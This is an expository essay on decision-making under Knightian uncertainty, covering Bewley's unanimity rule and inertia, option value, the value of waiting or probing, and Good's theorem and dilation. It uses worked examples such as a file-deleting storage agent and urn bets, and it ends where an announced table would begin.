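# Waiting, Probing and Reversible Action as Defaults When Plausible Models Disagree

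## Acting only on agreement, and the choices between acting and doing nothing

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will bring about. In the standard account, the agent gives each possible outcome of an action a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products to get the action's expected value. It then takes the action with the highest expected value. This requires a single probability for each outcome. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight argued that people in economic life very often lack one. He reserved the word "risk" for gambles with known odds, such as roulette, and used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows the odds.

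An agent facing Knightian uncertainty can keep several probability models in play and act only when the action looks better under all of them. This rule gives the agent good grounds for the actions it takes but no guidance when the models disagree, and it still has to choose what to do. The obvious fallback is to do nothing, but the agent could also wait, gather information, take the option that is easiest to undo, or ask a person.

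### The unanimity rule and inertia

The best-known version of the rule comes from Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which circulated from 1986. Bewley removes one axiom from the standard theory, completeness, which requires that an agent can rank any two gambles or else treat them as equal. The axioms he keeps require, roughly, that more is better, that preferences do not run in circles, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change their order. From them he derives a set of probability distributions such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

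Call that collection the model set, *C*: the probability models that the agent treats as plausible and does not average into one. Let *d* be the default action, the thing the agent does when the rule approves nothing else, and let *u* measure the value of outcomes. The unanimity rule, in the form that Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, give it, is then to choose an action *f* over *d* if and only if

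$$E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(d)] \quad \text{for every } P \in C.$$

If the inequality fails for even one *P*, the agent stays with *d*. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) describe a board of experts, one for each *P*, each with a veto.

The axioms alone do not imply that the agent stays with *d*. They yield only a partial ranking, which leaves the choice open when *f* beats *d* under some models and loses under others. Bewley therefore adds an inertia assumption, under which the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers the alternative. He acknowledges that rationality does not require inertia, since an agent could just as rationally pick an option it cannot compare with the status quo. He claims that inertia is consistent with rationality, and that without it choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary.

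Inertia also protects the agent from a money pump. Someone who picks haphazardly among incomparable options might pay a little to swap A for B, then swap B for C and C for A, and end up with the original option and less money. This can't happen if the agent swaps only when the new option is better under every model.

In the strictest version of Bewley's theory, the status quo is the planned behaviour the agent was already following when a new option appeared, so it need not mean doing nothing. For an agent halfway through a task, inertia means continuing the task.

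### Other ways to treat disagreement

Averaging weights each model, combines them into one, and maximises expected value under the combined model. It always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the weights. The worst-case rule (gamma-maximin in the statistical literature) selects the action whose lowest expected value across the models is highest, and needs neither weights nor a default. Maximality permits any option that no other option beats under every model, so when the models disagree about which of two options is better, it permits both.

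These rules partly agree with the unanimity rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case rule and maximality both reject an option if another has higher expected value under every model, and that both reduce to ordinary expected value when the set contains only one model.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows where these rules differ, using bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, a second pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a fourth pays 2.35 either way. Two further bets drop out because each has a lower expected payoff than one of these four at every probability in the range. An agent that settles on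 a single probability of heads takes the tails bet below 2/5, the 3-or-2 bet between 2/5 and 2/3, and the heads bet above 2/3, but it has no evidence for choosing one probability over another. The worst-case rule selects the sure 2.35, while maximality permits all four bets.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) credits maximality with not inventing a preference where the models support none. He also identifies its main fault, which is that it can permit an option that is not best under any probability in the range, such as the sure 2.35 in the coin example. A simpler problem for an agent that needs a fallback is that when maximality permits both acting and refraining, the agent still has to choose between them.

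The worst-case rule and inertia are closely related. Bastianello and colleagues restate a theorem by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler about an agent that ranks every pair of options. If the agent adopts every ranking that all the models share, and takes a sure thing over a gamble unless all the models rank the gamble at least as high, it must be following the worst-case rule. In effect, it practises inertia with the sure thing as its default. The two rules can differ when the default is itself a gamble.

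Bastianello and colleagues show that when an agent settles disputes in this way and expects to learn something later, it may make a choice now that it will regret once the information arrives. They fix this by enlarging the model set in a particular way, which creates more disagreement.

### Why the choice of default matters

Take an agent that tidies a company's storage and may delete a batch of old files. If nobody uses the files, deletion is worth +10. If somebody does, it is worth −40. Leaving them alone is worth 0 either way. Under model 1 the chance that the files are unused is 0.9, and under model 2 it is 0.4, so the expected value of deletion is:

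- Model 1: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5
- Model 2: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 40 = −20

If the default is to leave the files alone, the agent keeps them, because deletion is not better under model 2. Suppose instead that a retention policy purges old files at the end of each month unless somebody intervenes. Deletion is then the default, so the agent intervenes only if keeping the files is better under both models. Keeping them is worse by 5 under model 1, so the agent lets the purge go ahead, even though the probabilities and payoffs are the same as before. Under inertia, the default decides every case where the models disagree, so whoever set the default decided those cases in advance, perhaps without thinking about any of them.

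The worst-case rule keeps the files here whatever the policy, because the worst outcome is 0 if they are kept and −20 if they aren't. Averaging also keeps them unless model 1 has more than 0.8 of the weight.

Inertia can forgo a certain gain even when the default is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses Adam Elga's example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the model set contains every possible bias, the models disagree about whether to accept each bet on its own. An agent that is offered the bets one at a time and stays with the default therefore refuses both, although accepting both would have paid 5 however the coin landed.

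Bewley's framework solves this problem only for an agent that knows in advance it will be offered both bets. Besides inertia, Bewley assumes that the agent never adopts a plan when another plan beats it under every model, and accepting both bets beats refusing both under every model.

Bewley gives a less obvious example of the same problem. A person will earn either 3 or 5 in a later period, with the probability of the low income somewhere between 1/6 and 1/3, and borrows 2 against that income without considering that someone might offer insurance. When an insurer turns up, buying is better under some models and worse under others, so inertia leaves the person uninsured. Yet planning from the start to borrow a little more and to buy insurance if it was offered would have been better under every model, however small the chance of an offer. All the models can therefore favor a plan that includes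 a step they disagree about when it is considered alone.

### Between full action and doing nothing

Plans of this kind give the agent options between deleting the files and ignoring them. An intermediate default is a default to one of these options: waiting, probing, asking or acting reversibly. A probe is an action the agent takes mainly to get information. Formal work on AI sometimes includes a middle option of this sort. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a choice between acting at once, deferring and doing nothing.

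The storage agent has three such options. It can archive the files, which gives up a little of the benefit of deletion but makes a mistake easy to reverse. It can ask the owner, at a penalty of 1, and learn whether the files are used. Or it can wait a month, at a penalty of 2, and find out without asking. After asking or waiting, it deletes the files if they are unused and otherwise leaves them alone.

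| Option | If unused | If in use | Expected value, model 1 | Expected value, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +10 | −40 | +5 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | +8 | −2 | +7 | +2 |
| Ask the owner | +9 | −1 | +8 | +3 |
| Wait a month | +8 | −2 | +7 | +2 |

Every intermediate default beats both doing nothing and immediate deletion under both models, so the agent would switch to one of them even if the monthly purge were its default. Asking scores 1 higher than archiving and waiting under either model, so it is the only option in the table that maximality permits. The models still disagree as much as before about whether anyone uses the files, but an error now loses 1 or 2 instead of 40, so the disagreement no longer affects the choice. Economists call the gain from waiting "option value" and the gain from asking "the value of information."

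Echenique and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares the new option's lowest expected value with the default's highest. Asking still passes if the default is doing nothing, since asking is worth at least 3 and doing nothing is worth at most 0. It fails if the default is the scheduled purge, because deletion is worth 5 under model 1.

The table is weak evidence because its numbers were chosen to produce this result. If *p* is the chance that the files are unused, archiving and waiting are each worth 10*p* − 2, and asking is worth 10*p* − 1. Archiving and waiting therefore beat doing nothing in every model only if *p* is above 0.2 in each, and asking only if *p* is above 0.1 in each. A third model with *p* at 0.05 would rule out all three actions. Even with the original two models, raising the penalty for asking from 1 to 5 would make asking worth −1 under model 2. The table also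 depends on assumptions shared by both models: that the archive will restore properly, that the owner knows the answer and gives it honestly, and that a month is long enough. A model in which one of these fails may reverse the sign of an entry. Because the unanimity rule requires an action to beat doing nothing in every model, adding models can shrink the list of approved actions but never extend it.

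It is unclear how often real cases look like the table. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) describes agreement across every scenario as a demanding standard that leaves many pairs of options unranked. It proposes a weaker rule, which requires only that the worst cases agree among themselves and the best cases among themselves. Even this rule leaves deletion and doing nothing unranked, because deletion is worse in the worst case (−20 against 0) and better in the best case (+5 against 0). An agent can still look for new options, such as a less burdensome question or a safer archive, to find one that is acceptable under every model in the set. Whether it can usually find one depends on the conditions for agreement, and people who work on deep uncertainty disagree about how often those hold.

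The other dispute concerns probes that do damage. Suppose the storage agent cannot reach the owner, so it takes the files offline for an hour to see whether anything breaks. If the files are unused, nothing breaks and the agent deletes them, for +10. If they are in use, the outage scores −15. The probe is then worth +7.5 under model 1 and −5 under model 2. The models disagree about the probe as they did about deletion, so the unanimity rule returns the agent to its default without finding out which model was right.

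## The case for waiting

Waiting requires less than the other intermediate defaults. The agent doesn't need an archive, a test or anyone to ask, only the ability to make the same choice later. The standard argument for waiting comes from environmental economics in the 1970s. It assumes a single agreed probability for each outcome, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between models.

### Irreversibility and learning

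Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* and Claude Henry's paper on what he called the "irreversibility effect" showed that this rule can fail when a project destroys something permanently. The ordinary calculation compares developing a piece of land now with never developing it. This undervalues leaving the land alone, because an owner who waits can still develop it next year, and may know more by then, but can't undo development once it happens.

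*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. Suppose the owner waits one period and learns whether the forest's conservation value is high or low. Keeping the forest then yields a total of 320 if the value is high and 60 if it is low, while clearing it yields 140 either way. The owner would keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, ending up with 320 or 140. Promising at the start to keep the forest forever would yield 320 or 60, so waiting is at least as good as that promise whatever the odds. Whether waiting also beats clearing the forest at once depends on the odds and on how much a period of farming would earn.

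This argument applies even if the owner doesn't dislike risk and simply maximises expected value. Waiting helps only because the news can change what the owner does next. The OECD chapter also points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can settle the question.

Companies face the same problem. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can delay it while they learn about prices, costs and markets. This work can justify a firm in turning down projects that return far more than its cost of capital, which is why Avinash Dixit, quoted in Miao and Wang's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004), calls it "a theory of optimal inertia". Unlike Dixit's firm, which holds back because it may learn something, Bewley's agent holds back because its models disagree, even if it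 will never learn anything.

### Two measures of the gain

Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chances. Starting now also earns 5 that a later start would miss. An agent that waits will find out the project's value before it has to decide. Leaving interest aside, its options are worth:

- Never start: 0
- Start now: 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 + 5 = 25
- Wait, but learn nothing, then start: 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20
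- Wait, learn the value, then start only if it is 180: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40

Economists have two measures of what waiting adds here, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out how they differ. Let *S* be the value of starting now, *W*₀ the value of waiting without learning, and *W*₁ the value of waiting with learning. With never starting worth 0, the definitions are

$$\text{quasi-option value} = W_1 - W_0$$

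$$\text{real option value} = \max(S, W_1) - \max(S, 0)$$

Quasi-option value, which grew out of Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work, is what the agent gains by learning, given that it postpones. Here it is 40 − 20 = 20. Real option value, from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, is what the agent gains by being able to postpone instead of having to start now or never. Here it is 40 − 25 = 15. The difference of 5 is what the agent loses by starting late.

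Mixing them up leads to mistakes. An agent that compared the quasi-option value of 20 with the 25 from starting now would start at once and forgo 15. It would have left out what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to start later even without learning anything (also 20 here). Traeger's rule is to start now only if the project's net present value (25 here) exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value (40 here).

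An agent can also err by treating any positive quasi-option value as a reason to wait. If starting now earned an extra 30 instead of 5, starting would be worth 50 and waiting would still be worth 40. The quasi-option value would remain 20, but the real option value would be zero, so the agent should start.

Specialists have also confused the two. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how they are related, and Traeger reports that Fisher's published paper of 2000 tried to establish that they are equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ by the net gain or loss from postponing without learning, which is 20 − 25 = −5 in this example. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information for the whole decision. Without the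 news, this agent's best choice would be to start now for 25, so the news is worth 15 to it, not 20.

Real option value is the more useful number for an agent deciding whether to wait, because it equals the largest extra loss from delay that the agent could accept before waiting stopped being the best choice.

### When the models dispute the odds

Suppose the models disagree about *p*, the chance that the project is worth 180. Starting now is worth 120*p* − 35, and waiting for the news is worth 80*p*.

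| Chance of the good outcome | Never start | Start now | Wait, then decide | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −11 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 61 | 64 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 79 | 76 | 2 |

Waiting beats never starting whenever *p* is above 0, and beats starting now whenever *p* is below 0.875. If every model puts *p* between 0.2 and 0.8, waiting is better than both alternatives under every model, so it satisfies the unanimity rule. The models still disagree about how much the news is worth and about whether starting now beats never starting, which depends on whether *p* is above about 0.29. The agent can wait without settling either disagreement.

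This agreement is partly a matter of logic. Under any single model, free news can't lower the value of waiting, because an agent that follows the model could ignore the news. So quasi-option value is zero or positive under every model. The models can differ only on whether it outweighs the losses from delay.

Once a model with *p* = 0.95 is added, waiting is no longer best under every model, because under the new one starting now is worth 79 and waiting 76. The agent's choice then depends on its default. If the default is never to start, the agent still waits, because waiting beats that default under every model and starting now doesn't. If somebody has already scheduled the project to begin, the agent lets it begin, because starting is better than waiting under the new model. The worst-case rule selects waiting in both situations, since the lowest value of waiting is 16 and that of starting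 now is −11. Maximality permits both starting and waiting.

Doubt about whether the opportunity will last has the same effect. If *p* = 0.8 and there is a 10% chance that the opportunity lapses before the news arrives, waiting is worth 0.9 × 64 = 57.6, against 61 for starting now. Starting now becomes better once the chance of a lapse exceeds about 4.7% at *p* = 0.8, or 37.5% at *p* = 0.5.

The figures for waiting also depend on the agent acting on what it learns, which is a safe assumption when the information is conclusive. Suppose instead that the agent gets a forecast that is right 60% of the time. After a favourable forecast, Bayes' rule raises *p* from 0.8 to about 0.86 under one model and from 0.2 to about 0.27 under another. A late start is then worth about +63 under the first and −7 under the second, so an agent that needs unanimity doesn't start. It doesn't start after an unfavourable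 forecast either, so the forecast has no value to it. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, a favourable result raises the lower figure from 0.2 to 0.5. A late start is then worth 20 under that model, and both models favour starting. So under the unanimity rule, waiting is worthwhile only if the information could be strong enough to bring the models into agreement.

### Why disagreement can shorten or lengthen the wait

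Most of the theory on this subject assumes the worst-case rule, and the results don't all point the same way.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2007) studied an irreversible investment by a firm unsure which of several models describes its future profits. According to the summary in *Real Options under Ambiguity* (Roubaud, Lapied and Kast, 2010), widening the range of models lowers the value of the investment, while greater risk with known odds raises it, but both make the firm wait longer. In Nishimura and Ozaki's earlier model of job search, a wider range of models made the worker accept an offer sooner.

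Miao and Wang reconcile these results by distinguishing uncertainty about the payoff from waiting and uncertainty about the payoff from acting. In their example, a project costs 145 and is currently worth 100, and its value rises or falls by half in each of two periods. The investor discounts heavily, multiplying next period's payoffs by 0.2. After one rise, the project is worth 150, so investing immediately gains 5. If the investor is sure that a rise has probability 1/2, waiting for a second rise is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the probability might be either 1/2 or 1/4, the worst-case value of waiting is 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4, so the investor takes the 5. Disagreement about the probability shortens the wait because it lowers the value of waiting without changing the gain from investing immediately.

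They prove a general version for a project whose value the investor sees before committing. The investor mostly trusts a distribution *μ* of future values but gives weight *ε* to the possibility that any other distribution is correct. With cost *I*, discount factor *β* and a highest possible value of *b*, the investor should invest once the project's value reaches the threshold *x\** at which

$$x^* - I = \frac{\beta(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\beta}\int_{x^*}^{b}(x-x^*)\,d\mu .$$

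The left side is the gain from investing now and the right side is the gain from waiting for something better. A larger *ε* shrinks only the right side, so the threshold falls and the investor acts sooner.

If the project instead pays a stream of profits that remains uncertain after the investor commits, a larger *ε* shrinks both sides, but it shrinks the left side more. This is because the investor now fears low profits in every future period, whereas waiting loses only the chance of profits above the threshold. The threshold therefore rises, and the investor waits longer. Miao and Wang find a similar pattern for a firm deciding whether to shut down. The firm exits sooner if the uncertainty is about its own future profits, and later if it is about what it could earn elsewhere. When *ε* reaches 1, the investor trusts no distribution, and waiting has no option value.

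The project in the table shows both effects. Suppose *p* is 0.9 under every model, so that starting now is worth 73 and waiting is worth 72. If a model with *p* = 0.5 joins the set, the lowest value of starting falls to 25 and that of waiting to 40, so an agent using the worst-case rule now waits. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.8 under every model, but the chance of a lapse ranges from 0 to 10% across models. Starting is worth 61 under every model, while waiting could be worth as little as 57.6, so an agent using the worst-case rule starts. An agent with inertia and waiting as its default would keep waiting, because waiting is still worth more under one of the models.

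Later studies don't yield a simple rule. *Quasi-Option Value Under Ambiguity*, an abstract, finds that the value of learning stays positive and raises the value of delay by an amount that depends on the agent's attitude to ambiguity. Roubaud and colleagues object that the worst-case rule captures only extreme pessimism. In their more flexible model, dislike of ambiguity may delay investment, while a taste for it hastens investment. Chevalier-Roignant, Trigeorgis and colleagues, in *Real options under ambiguity with rare events*, find that the possibility of rare shocks generally makes a firm wait longer, although a high degree of ambiguity may reduce the value of waiting.

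### Learning too long and stopping too soon

In these models the agent chooses when to act, but the information usually arrives by itself. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) studies an agent that pays for every moment it spends learning and must eventually take one of two irreversible actions. In one example, the head of a biotech company is trying to establish that a new drug works. Proof arrives at random, at an average rate *λ*, but only if the drug works. Each month without proof therefore makes it less likely that the drug works, and an executive with a single probability *p* that it does gives up once *p* falls to some threshold.

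If the executive instead has a range of probabilities and applies the worst-case rule to each decision, the worst case early on is the lowest probability, at which the search is probably a waste of money. As the planned stopping date approaches, the executive worries more about abandoning a drug that works, so the worst case becomes the highest probability. The search still looks worthwhile at that probability, so the executive continues past the date that seemed right at the start.

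The mathematics of the model shows how long the overrun can be. While no proof arrives, Bayes' rule lowers the logarithm of the odds of success at the constant rate *λ*:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -\lambda .$$

The range of log-odds therefore keeps its width, Δ. An executive who continues until the highest probability reaches the threshold searches for Δ/*λ* longer than one who started with only the lowest probability. With a starting range from 0.2 to 0.8, Δ is 2 ln 4, or about 2.8. If proof takes a month on average when the drug works, the executive searches almost three months longer than somebody who started at 0.2, and about six weeks longer than somebody who started at even odds.

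An executive who foresees this may overcorrect. Auster and colleagues find that if the range of probabilities is wide enough, the executive begins to stop at random well before a person with a single probability would, to avoid being drawn into a search that goes on too long. The random stopping hedges between the possibilities that the drug works and that it doesn't. Widening the range makes the later search longer and the early stopping more frequent, so the length of the search becomes less predictable.

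An agent that follows the unanimity rule and keeps searching by default would share the first of these faults. It would give up only when every model favoured giving up, so it too would wait for the highest probability to reach the threshold. If it never looked ahead to its own later choices, it would have no reason to stop early at random.

The executive overruns partly because they can't commit their later self to a plan. If they could, they would choose the stopping date that suits the worst case as it looks at the outset, and keep to it. A deadline set in advance could therefore prevent the overrun, though the executive will want to break it when it arrives.

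Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, rule out this conflict between earlier and later choices by assumption. Their agent can pay to sample from an urn of unknown composition before betting on it, or can bet on an urn with known odds. As ambiguity increases, the agent samples for longer, until ambiguity passes a cutoff and the agent refuses to sample at all. Long searches and refusals to learn can therefore occur even when the agent's later choices don't conflict with its earlier ones.

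### Deferring because of indecision

In all of these arguments, waiting is valuable because new information may arrive. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, instead derive deferral from indecision. In their framework, an agent first chooses a menu of options and later picks an option from it. The agent has firm preferences between some pairs of menus but not others. When it has no firm preference, it follows a rule they call Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open."

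They show that if an agent follows this rule, meets two standard consistency conditions (independence and continuity), and is even slightly undecided about a single comparison, it must prefer flexibility everywhere. This means it never strictly prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it.

This rules out some sensible behaviour. Someone trying to give up smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes to one with them, although the second offers more choice. By this result, such a person can't also follow Cautious Deferral unless they are decided about everything. The same would be true of any agent that sometimes has good reason to limit its own options, as the biotech executive does in setting a deadline.

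Cautious Deferral can also conflict with inertia. In the storage example, inertia let the scheduled purge go ahead. Under Cautious Deferral, an undecided agent would postpone the purge because that keeps both options open, which seems the better outcome. But Pejsachowicz and Toussaert assume the deferral rule and derive its consequences, so their result doesn't show that deferring is beneficial. An agent that defers without any prospect of learning more may face the same choice tomorrow, along with any harm from the delay.

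### The irreversible costs of delay

The main objection to waiting is that it can be irreversible too. Climate policy is the standard example. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait, but the warming that happens during the wait may also be impossible to reverse. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, observe that these two irreversibilities "pull in opposite directions". A government therefore can't decide whether to act or wait just by trying to avoid irreversible steps.

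One reply is that option theory already accounts for the losses caused by delay. Real option value is what remains after subtracting those losses, and if nothing remains, the agent should act under the theory. The OECD chapter recommends including damage that occurs during the wait in the decision tree. It argues that the approach is still relevant when the probabilities are unknown, provided that waiting can reveal something about them, but it leaves open whether the approach covers every such problem.

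The reply works well for an agent with one model. An agent with several models has to subtract the damage done by delay from the gain from waiting under each one, and waiting remains best under all of them only if every result is positive. In the table, the gain from waiting rather than starting now is 15 at *p* = 0.5 but only 3 at *p* = 0.8. If delay caused another 4 of damage that starting now would prevent, waiting would no longer be best under every model, though it might still be comfortably better on average across the models. The damage done by delay is often as uncertain as the project, so the models will probably differ on that too.

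The case for waiting is strongest when the opportunity to act will almost certainly remain, little harm will occur in the meantime, and useful information will arrive on its own. If the agent has to do something to get the information, it is probing or asking rather than waiting, and both have their own drawbacks and risks.

Evidence on how much waiting is worth in practice is thin. The OECD chapter reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. People implicitly wanted compensation for giving up a year in which to learn more, equal to over 75% of what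 they would pay on average for the improvement. But this figure comes from a small sample's answers to a hypothetical question, and doesn't show that waiting would have led to better decisions about the lake.

### When expected learning favours acting sooner

Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting compares a choice that keeps every option open with one that closes them all, and it may not hold for other comparisons. Let *π* be the agent's probability for the good outcome after the news. Each option's expected value is a straight line in *π*. If the agent can still choose, the value of its position is the maximum of these lines. This maximum curves upward, so its average over good and bad news is at least as high as its value at the average *π*. If the agent has no choice left, the value is a single straight line and news adds nothing. Learning therefore favours the choice that keeps options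 open.

When the agent can choose how far to go, both the cautious and the bold choice usually leave something to decide later. New information then adds value to both, and may add more to the bold one. Hanemann therefore warns that some of his conclusions about option value need changing when development can be partial.

Consider a village with 100 units of water for two seasons and an even chance that a crop disease will strike in the second. Treating the disease takes 40 units, and without treatment the harvest fails. If the village can't find out in time whether the disease is coming, it has to set aside 40 units. It divides the other 60 equally, using 30 in the first season. Now suppose it will find out just before the second season. It can then use more water in the first season, because the reserve will be available for ordinary uses if the disease doesn't come. If its satisfaction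 grows with the logarithm of the water it uses, its best first-season amount is about 35.5 units. Expecting to learn makes the village less cautious, even though it can't recover the water it uses.

Larry Epstein treated the problem generally in his 1980 paper, *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Better information leads the agent to do more today if the benefit of doing slightly more today is a convex (upward-curving) function of the agent's later beliefs, and to do less if that function is concave (downward-curving).

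Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how serious the damage will be. They find that the prospect of better science leads to earlier prevention only if the agent's prudence is more than twice its risk aversion. For a utility function *u*, risk aversion here means −*u*″/*u*′ and prudence means −*u*‴/*u*″. In the common family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion *γ*, these equal *γ*/*c* and (*γ* + 1)/*c* at consumption *c*, so the condition reduces to *γ* < 1. A value of *γ* = 2, well within the range economists commonly use, doesn't meet it. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, treat the precautionary principle as one that economic theory supports only under certain conditions.

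Costs that change over time can also overturn the standard result that irreversibility favours policies on a smaller scale than a short-sighted planner would choose. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, shows that this can happen if, for example, enlarging the investment later means paying a fixed cost. A town that would have to bring back the engineers and machinery to raise a flood wall may do better to build it high in the first place. If the benefits per unit rise over time, the best scale is at least as large as the one a short-sighted planner would choose.

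Even if an agent's models agree on how much it will learn and how likely each outcome is, the agent still needs to know the curvature of its utility function to tell whether the prospect of learning should make it more cautious today.

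## The case for gathering information first

An agent that can't count on useful information arriving by itself can run a test, take a measurement or consult a supervisor. The case for doing so before choosing rests on the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's decision if the agent has a single probability model. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) connect this theorem with A. J. Ayer's demand that any account of scientific method advise scientists to pursue free evidence.

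The theorem fails for an agent with several models. Such an agent may, by its own rules, pay to stay ignorant.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose one action and can first learn which of several findings, *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, is true. Let *P*(*E*ₖ) be the probability of a finding and *V*(*a* | *E*ₖ) the expected value of action *a* given that finding. An agent that doesn't learn has to take the same action whatever the truth is, so the best it can expect is the highest average:

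$$\max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,V(a \mid E_k)$$

An agent that learns can pick the best action for each finding, so it expects the average of the highest values:

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a V(a \mid E_k)$$

Let *a\** be the best action without learning. After any finding, the best action is at least as good as *a\**, because *a\** is still available. The expected value of choosing after learning is therefore at least as high as that of choosing *a\** without learning. The difference is the value of information. It is zero if *a\** is best whatever the finding, and positive if some finding with a positive probability would make another action strictly better.

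Bradley and Steele illustrate this with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin selects the urn from which a marble is drawn, and the agent can bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without knowing which urn was selected, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it can find out first, it will bet only if the urn is X, which gives an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The information is therefore worth 0.5. If X instead holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse, the bet is worth 2.2 when the urn is X and −0.2 when it is Y. Learning which urn was selected now raises the agent's expected value only from 1 to 1.1.

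The theorem is about averages, so learning can still lead to a disappointing result. An agent that learns the coin selected Y gets 0, less than the 1 it could have expected from betting without learning the result, but learning was still the better choice beforehand.

"Free" here means that learning carries no penalty and changes neither the available actions nor the value of any outcome. Being told who the murderer is before reading *Murder on the Orient Express* doesn't meet this condition, because it spoils the book. A probe that damages the thing it tests doesn't meet it either. When information does carry a penalty, its value is the largest penalty the agent should accept to get it. In the storage example, a conclusive answer about whether anyone uses the files is worth 4 under both models, because it raises the expected value from 5 to 9 under model 1 and from 0 to 4 under model 2.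 This is well above the penalty of 1 for asking the owner.

Good also assumed that the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and will then choose the action with the highest expected value. A less obvious assumption is that the agent can tell what it has learned. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, describes a clock whose single hand points to one of four positions. An observer who looks from a distance can rule out only the position opposite the hand. One bet pays 0.40 if the position is even and loses 0.60 if it is odd, and another does the reverse. Without looking, the observer values each bet at −0.10 and refuses both. If the hand is at 1, a look leaves positions 4, 1 and 2, so the observer thinks an even position twice as likely as an odd one, bets on even, and loses. Looking leads to a losing bet at every other position too. An observer who knew exactly which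 three positions remained could infer that the hand was at the middle one, but this observer's view is too blurred to know that. Free information can therefore harm even an agent with a single model if the agent misjudges what its evidence is.

### The urns with unknown contents

In Bradley and Steele's next version of the example, each urn still holds ten marbles, and there are ten black and ten white in total, but the agent doesn't know how the colours are divided between the urns. Let *q* be the fraction of black marbles in X, so that the fraction in Y is 1 − *q*. The agent's model set contains a model for every *q* from 0 to 1.

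Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 and the bet is worth 1 under every model. If the agent learns that the urn is X, the probability of black becomes *q* and the bet is worth 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1, which ranges from −1 to 3 across the models. If the agent learns that the urn is Y, the bet is worth 3 − 4*q*, which has the same range. Statisticians call it dilation when every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities for an event.

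An agent that follows the worst-case rule declines the bet once it learns which urn the marble will come from, whichever urn it is, because the bet could then be worth −1 and declining is worth 0. If it foresees this, it values learning the urn at 0 and not learning it at 1, so it would give up any amount up to 1 to avoid learning it.

The unanimity rule with inertia gives the same result. Suppose the default is not to bet. Without learning, betting beats the default by 1 under every model, so the agent bets. If the agent learns that the urn is X, betting beats the default only under models with *q* above 0.25. If it learns that the urn is Y, betting beats the default only under models with *q* below 0.75. In both cases the agent stays with the default. Learning therefore yields 0 and ignorance yields 1 under every model, so every model supports paying up to 1 to stay ignorant.

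This seems to contradict Good's theorem, which applies to each model separately. Bradley and Steele explain why by treating the set of models as a committee. Mrs. Black believes all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White believes they are all in Y. The table gives the value of each plan according to these two and to a third member, who thinks each urn holds five marbles of each colour.

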